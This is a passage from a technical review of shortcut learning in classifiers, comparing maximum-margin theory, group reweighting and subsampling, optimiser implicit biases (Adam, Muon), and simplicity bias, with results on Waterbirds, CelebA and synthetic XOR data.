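*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) simulates data with a nearly perfect stable feature, a shortcut four times as large and 1,200 noise coordinates. Ordinary logistic regression used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the minority through the noise. With equal group weights, worst-group accuracy was good at first but fell as training continued. We would expect this if the early steps follow a weighted average in which the shortcut cancels out, and the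 later steps approach a limit that does not depend on the example weights.

### Dropping majority examples

Subsampling removes majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Each removed example takes a constraint with it, so the maximum-margin classifier changes if any of the removed examples were support vectors. Dropping some of the identical images in the four-point dataset changes nothing. In the data of Puli and colleagues it changes a lot. The table uses the earlier approximation for Gaussian noise, with 800 coordinates, a shortcut of size 10 and 100 minority examples:

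| Training set | Stable, shortcut | New majority accuracy | New minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples, with any example weights | 0.56, 0.62 | 99% | 45% |
| 100 examples from each group | 0.25, 0 | 72% | 72% |

The classifier no longer relies on the shortcut, but it now uses noise to fit much of the small training set. Puli and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting.

Idrissi and colleagues made the same comparison with neural networks on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, where the task is to say how two sentences relate and negation words are the shortcut. They first tuned every method freely, then allowed only the weakest weight decay and no early stopping. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

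| Method | Freely tuned | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Equal group weights | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Equal group sizes | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Without regularisation, reweighting loses more than half its advantage over ordinary training, while subsampling keeps nearly all its accuracy. This is close to what the theory predicts for linear classifiers, although the theorem doesn't directly apply to these networks. When subsampling equalised only the classes, not the groups, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 61.1% under weak regularisation, so a smaller training set isn't enough by itself to preserve accuracy.

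The CelebA results of Sagawa and colleagues also fit the prediction. Reweighting failed in their large networks but helped the smallest one, which had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. That network still misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, so it had not separated the data.

### Where example weights do work

When no linear classifier separates the data, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights, and reweighting the examples moves that minimum. Stromberg and colleagues study this case because people often retrain only the last layer of a network, on a dataset not much larger than the layer.

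The theory concerns a rare and a common class, not groups defined by a shortcut, and its explicit formulas are for the squared loss. Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the data, there are five examples per coordinate, and the class centres lie two standard deviations from the origin. The usual rule would give the rare class four times the weight, to match the ratio of class sizes, while the theory's formula gives it seven times the weight. With the formula's weight, the error is about 5.5% in both classes, compared with 9.1% when one drops common examples instead. Dropping examples discards useful data and has no compensating advantage here. With fewer than 2.5 examples per coordinate, no example weight would make the two errors equal.

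A perfect stable feature makes the data separable however many examples there are, so reweighting such data never changes the limit of logistic regression. It can still change the least-squares solution. In the earlier example, the stable feature had a strength of 0.5 or 1.5 and 95% of examples were in the majority. Least squares gave average contributions of 0.43 from the stable feature and 0.51 from the shortcut. Equal group weights change these to 0.8 and 0, and raise the margin on weak minority examples from −0.30 to 0.40. Reweighting therefore removes the shortcut reliance that Lim and colleagues describe, at least in this example, but not the reliance in Puli and colleagues' theorem.

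### Losses with heavier tails

Puli and colleagues mention 1/(1 + m^K) as a loss that keeps falling but does not lead to the maximum-margin classifier. They leave its effect on shortcuts to future work, but the four-point dataset partly shows what that effect is.

For large margins this loss is close to m^(−K), and its slope shrinks like m^(−(K+1)). With a background of size 1, the majority margin a + c then grows at a rate proportional to p(a + c)^(−(K+1)), so (a + c)^(K+2) grows in proportion to pt. The minority margin a − c follows the same rule with 1 − p in place of p. The ratio of the two margins therefore settles at

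(a + c)/(a − c) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K+2)).

This gives the final ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable feature's:

| Tail of the loss | 90% majority | 95% majority | 99% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| K = 4 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| K = 10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Group sizes affect only the path of gradient descent when the loss has an exponential tail, but they also affect the limit when the tail is polynomial. Some reliance on the shortcut is then permanent, though it never becomes dominant or causes errors on these four points. Moving away from the maximum margin can therefore increase shortcut reliance. Equal group weights have a lasting effect under a polynomial-tailed loss, since p = ½ makes the ratio zero.

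Another option is to keep the exponential tail and rescale the margins inside it, which changes the solution in the limit, whereas multiplying the loss by a constant does not. Stromberg and colleagues cite work showing that losses of this kind succeed on separable data where reweighting fails. If majority examples are at (1, 1) and minority examples at (2, −1), the maximum-margin weights are (2/3, 1/3). If we halve each minority margin before it enters the loss, those examples need a margin of at least 2 instead of 1, and the solution becomes (1, 0).

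### Each optimiser has its own margin

Gradient descent leads to the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm because each step lowers the loss as fast as possible for its Euclidean length. If we instead limit how far any single weight may move, the best step moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Repeating this step leads to the separator with the largest margin for a given bound on the largest weight.

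The two limits can disagree about shortcuts. Take a stable feature of size 1 and two shortcuts of size 0.6 that always agree with the label in training:

- The Euclidean maximum-margin classifier has weights proportional to the sizes, (1, 0.6, 0.6). The contributions are in the ratio 1 : 0.36 : 0.36. If both shortcuts flip, the total is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and the prediction is right.
- With a bound on the largest weight, all three weights are equal. The contributions are in the ratio 1 : 0.6 : 0.6. If both shortcuts flip, the total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the prediction is wrong.

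The ranking reverses if the shortcut is one large feature and the stable information is spread over several small ones, so neither norm is safer in general. With three stable coordinates of size 1 and one shortcut of size 2, flipping the shortcut gives 3 − 4 = −1 for the Euclidean classifier, which gets the example wrong, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the other, which still gets it right.

### Adam and its stability constant

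Adam, the default optimiser for many neural networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step is exactly a sign step when ε = 0.

Published theorems differ on Adam's limit on separable data. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that Adam maximises the margin subject to a bound on the size of the largest weight, while Puli and colleagues cite proofs of a bias similar to that of gradient descent. The stability constant ε, which is added to the denominator of Adam's step, probably explains the difference. Gradients go to zero on separable data, so a fixed ε, unless it is zero, eventually becomes much larger than the other term in the denominator. The step is then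 roughly the gradient divided by ε, which is gradient descent with a very large step size.

In practice, the theorem without the constant seems to be the better guide. Suppose there is one training point at (1, 0.6, 0.6), with the exponential loss, a step size of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. A classifier trained from zero with a simplified Adam that doesn't average over past gradients gets the double flip wrong until the loss has fallen to about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes about 11 million steps. With gradient descent, the classifier gets it right from the first step.

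In the benchmark experiments on margin control, Puli and colleagues trained their image networks with Adam and their text networks with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. Their theorem is about the Euclidean maximum-margin solution, but ordinary training may not have been converging to that solution in these runs. Margin control did improve the results, but the gains are weak evidence for a bias towards the Euclidean maximum margin.

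### Muon and spectral margins

Muon, a newer optimiser now popular for training language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it keeps the gradient matrix's singular directions but sets all its singular values to 1. The matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weights, and earlier work showed that ideal Muon maximises the margin for that norm.

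Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that practical Muon converges to the same Euclidean maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent, rather than the spectral-norm one. Exact Muon sets the gradient's nonzero singular values to 1. Practical Muon approximates this by dividing the gradient by its norm plus a stability constant, then applying a fixed number of polynomial steps, usually five. The result assumes both the constant and the fixed number of steps. For a single training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the Euclidean solution has diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2, while the spectral solution has 1/3 and 1/3.

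The proof writes each Muon step as a gradient step plus an error of the order of the squared gradient. These errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient-descent path. Because the length of that path grows like log t, the two directions agree in the limit. Setting the constant to zero does not guarantee the spectral limit, because five polynomial steps can then lead to a direction that maximises neither margin.

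The same mechanism probably explains why the Adam theorems differ, and its practical relevance is doubtful here too. The usual constant is 10⁻⁷, and the standard polynomial steps multiply very small singular values by about 485. The gradient therefore has to fall well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the step is close to a gradient step. For inputs of length 1, the theorem for the logistic loss also requires a step size below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

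Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, ask which of the two limits generalises better. Each of their inputs combines a signal shared by the class with noise specific to the example, and some training labels are wrong. They call the noise a "shortcut", but it has no correlation with the label and serves only for memorising. In one simulation with 100 examples and 45% wrong labels, they changed only how the noise was arranged:

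- If the noise of all examples shared one singular direction, spectral descent was almost perfect on new data and gradient descent was close to chance.
- If the noise was spread over many directions, gradient descent did much better.

The difference between the norms may explain this. Memorising examples through many separate directions raises many singular values but not the largest, so memorising a hundred examples increases the spectral norm little more than memorising one. The Euclidean norm grows with every memorised example. In the margin account, a classifier relies on a shortcut because memorising the minority requires only a small increase in the norm, so spectral descent might make the problem worse when noise is dispersed. This can't be tested in the model, which has no label-correlated shortcut. Braun and colleagues also found that a single spectral step could fit every training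 label and generalise well, while further training made the classifier worse.

### Experiments that compare optimisers

Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on three tasks, each with an easy shortcut. In the first, images of zeros had a red patch and images of ones and twos had a green patch, with the colours swapped in the test set. In the second, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. In the third, each example had 50 binary inputs, and the label depended on eight of them while the shortcut depended on one.

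| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches, accuracy after the swap | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary inputs, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam did better than SGD every time, though in the second task the shortcut clearly dominated under both optimisers. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The proposed explanation is that SGD tends to learn simple features, while Adam learns a richer set. The supporting theorems concern two-layer networks and set Adam's stability constant to zero.

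Much of what margin control gained on Waterbirds was also available from tuning ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues trained the same type of image network as Puli and colleagues, but with SGD instead of Adam. Ordinary training with SGD reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% with Adam and 80.5% for the best margin-control result. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 79.7% with SGD and 72.8% with Adam. On CivilComments, where both groups used AdamW, Idrissi and colleagues reached 61.3% and Puli and colleagues 60.1%. On the image datasets, Idrissi and colleagues also tried more settings, trained for longer and did best on Waterbirds with batches of four images, while Puli and colleagues used a fixed batch size of 128, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

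Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that the ranking of optimisers can depend on the data. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the label, so that the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly in training. At the original brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. When a digit carried the pixel of a different digit, the SGD network's prediction more often matched the digit, while the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

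The same is true of the linear examples, where a feature's contribution under the Euclidean norm grows with the square of its size. Gradient descent therefore favours the larger feature, and an optimiser that evens out the features helps only when the larger one is the shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues explain their result by the course of training, in which gradient descent learns strong features first, whereas Muon learns all features at once. They compared peak accuracies, reached before the end of training, so their result supports this explanation at least as well as one based on limiting margins.

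### Learning rate and weight decay

Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points under ordinary training. They tried learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ with four strengths of weight decay. They think that a large learning rate and strong weight decay keep margins small by making training unstable. The best model had a loss of about 0.4, which implies a margin of about 0.7 if all its margins were equal. In the run with the lower learning rate, the minority had a higher loss than the majority.

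Barsbey and colleagues instead emphasise confident mistakes on minority examples. They varied the learning rate on two synthetic tasks, four composite image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Minority examples made up 2.5% or 10% of the synthetic and composite sets. Higher learning rates were associated with better accuracy on data without the shortcut correlation and with more use of the stable feature. Confident mistakes could matter because, if majority margins are at 5 and minority margins at −5, a 5% minority supplies 89% of the sum of the coefficients in the logistic gradient. The correction of these mistakes and the limiting of margins could both occur, at different points in one run.

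A larger learning rate also moves the weights further per step, so on the training account it might leave less of the early bias. That doesn't fit the CelebA run well, because a loss of 0.4 means training had not gone far. Another possible explanation is that training stopped before the network fit CelebA's wrong labels.

The effect of weight decay is even less clear. Idrissi and colleagues' five best ordinary runs on CelebA all used a weight decay of 0.1, the second-strongest of five options, but their best run on Waterbirds used 0.001. Strong weight decay seems to have helped on CelebA, even though stronger penalties on the weights lowered accuracy in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment.

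## Do the linear results hold in neural networks?

Training a linear classifier only sets the weights on fixed features, while training a neural network also changes the features themselves. Training can therefore change how large a feature is inside the network. A shortcut can also be simpler than the stable feature. For example, the colour of a background probably takes less computation to detect than the shape of a bird.

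Most research on neural networks shows that they rely on shortcuts, which all four accounts predict. An experiment tests the margin account only if it changes how strongly training favours large margins or uses data on which the maximum-margin classifier is known to ignore the shortcut.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies every output by a fixed power of that number. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, have this property if no unit adds a constant to its input. The power is then the number of layers, so doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its outputs by eight.

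Multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore divide the smallest training margin by the norm of the weights raised to the same power. They prove that a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The theorem covers the logistic and exponential losses, and for ReLU networks it assumes infinitely small steps.

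In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the KKT conditions of the hard-margin problem, which here minimizes the norm of all the network's weights. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier but not for a deeper network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends at a smaller margin than the best one.

They also show that the limit is a maximum-margin linear classifier for a particular kernel, given by the inner products of the network's gradients at the limiting weights. The geometric account could therefore apply at the end of training, but the sizes of the features it applies to depend on training, so one can't measure them directly from the data.

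Convergence is slow in neural networks too. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate, and its normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still growing at the end. With a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, almost seven times as much, so an ordinary training run can evidently stop far from its limit.

### Simplicity bias

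An older explanation of shortcuts in networks is simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible by that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, on which the two classes alternate in separate bands, needs more, such as four pieces for five bands.

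In one experiment, networks trained on data with one linear feature and many five-band features used only the linear feature, although each feature predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the five-band features between examples had no effect on the predictions, even when there were 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing from the data, so they could learn the five-band features.

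The preference persisted when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear feature could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each seven-band feature could classify all of them. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy and relied only on the linear feature, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

Shah and colleagues say that this leaves the network with a smaller margin than it could have, because a boundary that used all the features would lie much farther from the data. Their finding need not contradict the margin account, because they measure the margin as a distance in the input space, while the theorem for homogeneous networks is about the margin relative to the norm of the weights. Computing a banded feature takes extra units and therefore extra norm, so a network could have a large margin relative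 to its norm and a small one in the input space.

Their own theorem is more relevant to the margin account. It shows that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature, relies almost entirely on the linear one after a fixed number of steps. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any margin above 1, so a network can ignore a predictive feature even when the loss does not keep rewarding larger margins.

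Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity bias can't explain why the linear classifiers studied by Puli and colleagues rely on the shortcut. In their data, the shortcut and the stable feature are equally simple, since each is a single coordinate and needs only a linear boundary. They differ only in scale. Simplicity bias is at most an additional cause when a shortcut is simpler than the stable feature.

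### A linear shortcut and an XOR feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze the case where the shortcut is simpler than the feature that determines the label. Each input has d coordinates, all 1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, which no linear classifier can compute from those two coordinates. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, called the minority. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

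The network has two layers and p ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers with the logistic loss, starting from small random weights and using new examples at every step. XOR determines the label without error, so it is a perfect stable feature.

The shortcut grows first because of how ReLU units respond to the two features. An example changes a unit's input weights only if the unit is on, that is, if w·x is positive. At the start, all margins are close to zero, so every example has about the same coefficient in the gradient. A typical unit is on for half the examples, and the shortcut agrees with the label in most of them. The average push on the unit's shortcut weight is ½ − λ times the size of its output weight.

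The push towards the stable feature almost cancels. The two patterns with the label +1, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), push a unit's weights in opposite directions, so a net push remains only if the unit is on for one pattern and off for the other. That requires the noise in the unit's input to be smaller than the stable feature's contribution. Initially, this is true for a fraction of examples of order 1/√d. With d = 100 and λ = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give a push of 0.4 for the shortcut and about 0.04 for the stable feature in a typical unit.

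Training then goes through three phases, where η is the step size:

- **Phase Ia** takes about √(log d / d)/η steps. In some units the shortcut weight starts with the opposite sign to the output weight, and these units correct it.
- **Phase Ib** takes about log log d / η steps. A larger shortcut weight increases the output weight and the other way round, so both grow geometrically. The stable feature's weights also grow geometrically, but with a head start that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network's prediction is simply the shortcut's value on almost every input.
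- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the stable feature hardly grows at all.

### How large majority margins hold back the stable feature

In Phase II the network gives almost every majority example roughly the same margin, γ, and almost every minority example a margin of about −γ. The coefficient of a majority example in the logistic gradient is 1/(1 + e^γ), and that of a minority example is 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). If we weight these by the group sizes, the net push on the shortcut is

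(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) − λ/(1 + e^(−γ)) = 1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

This is positive until γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.20 for a 10% minority. The linear four-point dataset has a similar limit at half that value, because the stable feature soon dominates and makes all the margins positive. Here the minority examples are still misclassified, and the logistic loss limits the coefficient of a misclassified example to 1, so they counteract the majority less.

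Growth in the shortcut slows the growth of the stable feature in two ways. First, majority examples have large margins γ, so their coefficients shrink like e^(−γ) and they contribute little to further learning. Second, the shortcut determines whether most units are on or off, so the stable feature rarely affects this any more, although its early growth depended on doing so.

The first effect is a form of gradient starvation that leaves out the minority examples. The network still gets these wrong, and their coefficients stay close to 1. With enough of them, the network could learn the stable feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar exclude this by requiring λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so that the minority's share goes to zero as the number of coordinates grows. They call this an "extreme" correlation, and only the Phase II analysis needs this assumption.

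If this condition holds, along with others on the step size, width, batch size and starting weights, Theorem 3.2 bounds the network's accuracy after about log(d)/η steps. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a large constant C, the accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority. Earlier work proved that without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers almost the same number of examples when the starting weights are not too small, so neither the network's size nor a shortage of data explains its failure on the minority.

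The theorem supports the training account more than the margin account. LaBonte and Muthukumar identify the maximum-margin classifier as a network of four units that computes XOR and ignores the shortcut. The trained network relies on the shortcut because it is still far from the maximum-margin limit. Memorising the minority plays no part, since no example appears twice. Large margins do matter, but only because they weaken the gradient.

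A fixed training set might give a different result. By a rough count, computing the shortcut with a margin of 1 takes two units and a squared weight norm of 4, while the four-unit XOR network needs 5.7. A network that used the shortcut for the majority would therefore have some norm left to memorise a small minority, even though the shortcut is no larger than any other coordinate. In the linear data of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut needed a larger scale to have this advantage. The maximum-margin argument may therefore extend to stable features that are more complex than the shortcut without being smaller in scale, but Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover that case.

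### When the network learns both features

LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated weaker correlations, using 100 coordinates, ten units and a step size of 0.05. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, and several units learned the stable feature around step 500. In a wider network of 50 units, the minority margins eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly.

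The network retained the shortcut. Its units split into two sets, one for each feature, and the set for the stable feature was larger when the minority was larger. This resembles the result on the linear four-point dataset with a large background, where the shortcut dominates for a while and then keeps some weight without causing errors.

With these settings, log(d)/η is about 90 steps, ignoring the theorem's constants. So the theorem may describe only an early part of a realistic run, unless the minority is extremely small.

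A simplified model of a single unit gives an idea of how long the shortcut stays ahead. It starts with the shortcut at its ceiling, γ\* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and a tiny weight on the stable feature. That weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ\*, with the majority and the minority each supplying half of the push. If it starts at 0.001, the formula gives:

| Minority share | Ceiling γ\* | Growth rate | Time until the stable feature overtakes |
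|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

(Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.)

When the minority is small, the time is roughly inversely proportional to the minority's share, as it was for the errors in the linear example. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open a full analysis of the whole network.

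The separate sets of units would explain why retraining only the last layer can work so well. In Vasudeva and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle experiment, this retraining greatly raised worst-group accuracy, so the network must already have learned a good deal about the stable feature, even though its output followed the shortcut.

### Predictivity and availability

In the XOR data, the shortcut is easier to learn but less reliable. Hermann and colleagues varied these two properties separately. They call the first availability and the second predictivity, which is how often a feature's sign gives the correct label.

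In their artificial data, the stable feature and the shortcut are two correlated, normally distributed numbers. Each number multiplies its own random direction in 100-dimensional space, and the input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. Making one feature larger in this sum increases its availability without changing its predictivity. The stable feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut between 50% and 90%.

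They trained each model on 3,200 examples, then tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They measured how much more closely the model's predictions followed the shortcut than the stable feature, then subtracted the same measure for the statistically optimal classifier. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier gives the stable feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, relative to each feature's spread.

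Networks often preferred the more available feature, even when it was less predictive. This bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a bias.

Image networks showed the same preference. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. On images sampled from Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 99%, the network relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. It recognised more birds on mismatched backgrounds when the experimenters enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

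These experiments varied the features and the architecture but not the preference for large margins, so they don't test the margin explanation, though their results are consistent with it. The stable feature in the artificial data is also noisy, whereas the margin explanation mainly concerns stable features that predict the label perfectly.

### Why the linear models showed no bias

Hermann and colleagues conclude that a shortcut bias is inevitable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer but absent in a linear one. Puli and colleagues and Lim and colleagues do find shortcut reliance in linear models. The apparent conflict arises because the artificial data used by Hermann and colleagues leaves out everything that produced that reliance.

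The inputs have 100 coordinates but lie in a two-dimensional plane, because the only variation is in the two features. A linear classifier therefore has no spare dimensions to use for memorising exceptions. The classes overlap, and even the best classifier gets only about 92% of examples right when both features have 90% predictivity. Because of this overlap, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights, and the maximum-margin bias doesn't arise. With enough examples, both the logistic and the squared loss lead to the optimal boundary, whatever the scale of the features. All the linear accounts therefore predict no excess reliance once training has converged.

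A network with hidden units can curve its decision boundary around individual examples in the plane, so it may be able to separate data that a linear classifier can't. If so, the maximum-margin bias could return. The experiments do not show whether this explains the networks' bias.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Its test can't detect a bias in a linear network, because the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction in this setting. For ReLU networks, the test uses a quadratic approximation to the kernel of a very wide two-layer network and measures how rescaling a feature changes the alignment between the original and altered predictions.

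For the ReLU network, the first eight derivatives of this alignment are the same for both features. Only the ninth differs, in favour of the feature with the larger product of size and average strength, so the effect is tiny. If one feature contributes twice as much to the average input as the other, the theorem's formulas imply that halving the larger feature reduces the alignment from 1 to about 0.9999998. One of the trained networks showed a bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, and something else must explain biases that large.

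### What measurements on ResNets show

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simpler result about the start of training. They also assume that the kernel stays constant. If α is the majority's share, the network initially gets the majority right and the minority wrong whenever

(shortcut's strength) × (2α − 1) > (stable feature's strength).

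In the four-point dataset, each feature's strength is its squared size, and this is the condition for the shortcut to dominate after the first gradient step. With a 95% majority, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut must be only about 11% stronger than the stable feature.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, gave it complete images of landbirds on land, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. Its outputs for the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than its outputs for the birds. This result agrees with the theorem about early training, but it doesn't show why a network still relies on the background at the end of training. The margin account doesn't depend on this result.

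Lim and colleagues tried to connect early learning speed with the final predictions of their ResNet-18, which had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They assigned the shortcut labels by hand, from the network's test predictions. On Waterbirds the network labelled these shares of each group as waterbirds:

| | Water background | Land background |
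|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Landbird | 24.0% | 0.6% |

The background clearly influences the predictions, but the shortcut label differs from the true label only because one of these figures, 47.2%, is just below half. The corresponding figure for blond men in CelebA was 40.4%.

They then compared how well each label matched the patterns that the network learns fastest. For a set of n images with labels g and kernel matrix K, their measure of availability is

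gᵀKg / (n‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After 1,000 training steps, the shortcut label scored higher than the true label on both datasets. On Waterbirds the difference was between 0.015 and 0.018, depending on the loss.

This difference is hard to interpret. The measurement used 500 random training images, and the two labels differ on only 56 of all 4,795, so on average about six images in each sample account for the whole difference. Class imbalance could also produce it. If the kernel had the same value for every pair of images, the measure would be the square of the average label, which is 0.287 for the true label and 0.313 for the shortcut label, which marks fewer images as waterbirds. This difference of 0.026 is larger than the measured one, even though such a kernel contains no information about backgrounds.

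Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They shrank the birds and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and the network first learned to classify every image as a landbird. A label based only on the background had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the final predictions were closer to the background label. So the availability measure did not identify the feature the network ended up relying on.

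### Changing the loss or the starting weights

Lim and colleagues also tested the margin account more directly by training the same networks with the logistic loss, the squared loss and spectral decoupling. The averages they reported for Waterbirds and CelebA could hide small gains in the worst group.

Coloured digits give a cleaner comparison because the classes are about equal in size. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit's colour matched the label in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. A two-layer ReLU network reached a test accuracy of about 92% with each loss, compared with more than 98% on ordinary MNIST. Limiting the margins didn't restore the lost accuracy, at least at the one penalty strength tested. This is evidence that a shortcut can cause errors in a network without a preference for large margins.

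A network that followed the colour would have been right about half the time on this test set, so the result is not evidence that the shortcut dominated. The predictions matched the colour more closely than the digit only early in training, even though the colour was more available. The network learned the colour faster, but the digit had more influence on its final predictions, as can also happen with features in linear classifiers.

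The network's starting weights made a larger difference in another experiment, which used only the cross-entropy loss. Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on a set in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on fur colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied mostly on species.

The linear theory has no counterpart to this result in the limit of long training, because a linear classifier's starting weights don't affect the direction it converges to on separable data. A network's starting weights can affect which solution it approaches, since the KKT conditions may have several. Starting weights that encode the stable feature also make it more available from the first step. Puli and colleagues used pretrained networks for all their benchmarks, so their results depend on both the loss and what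 the networks learned in pretraining.
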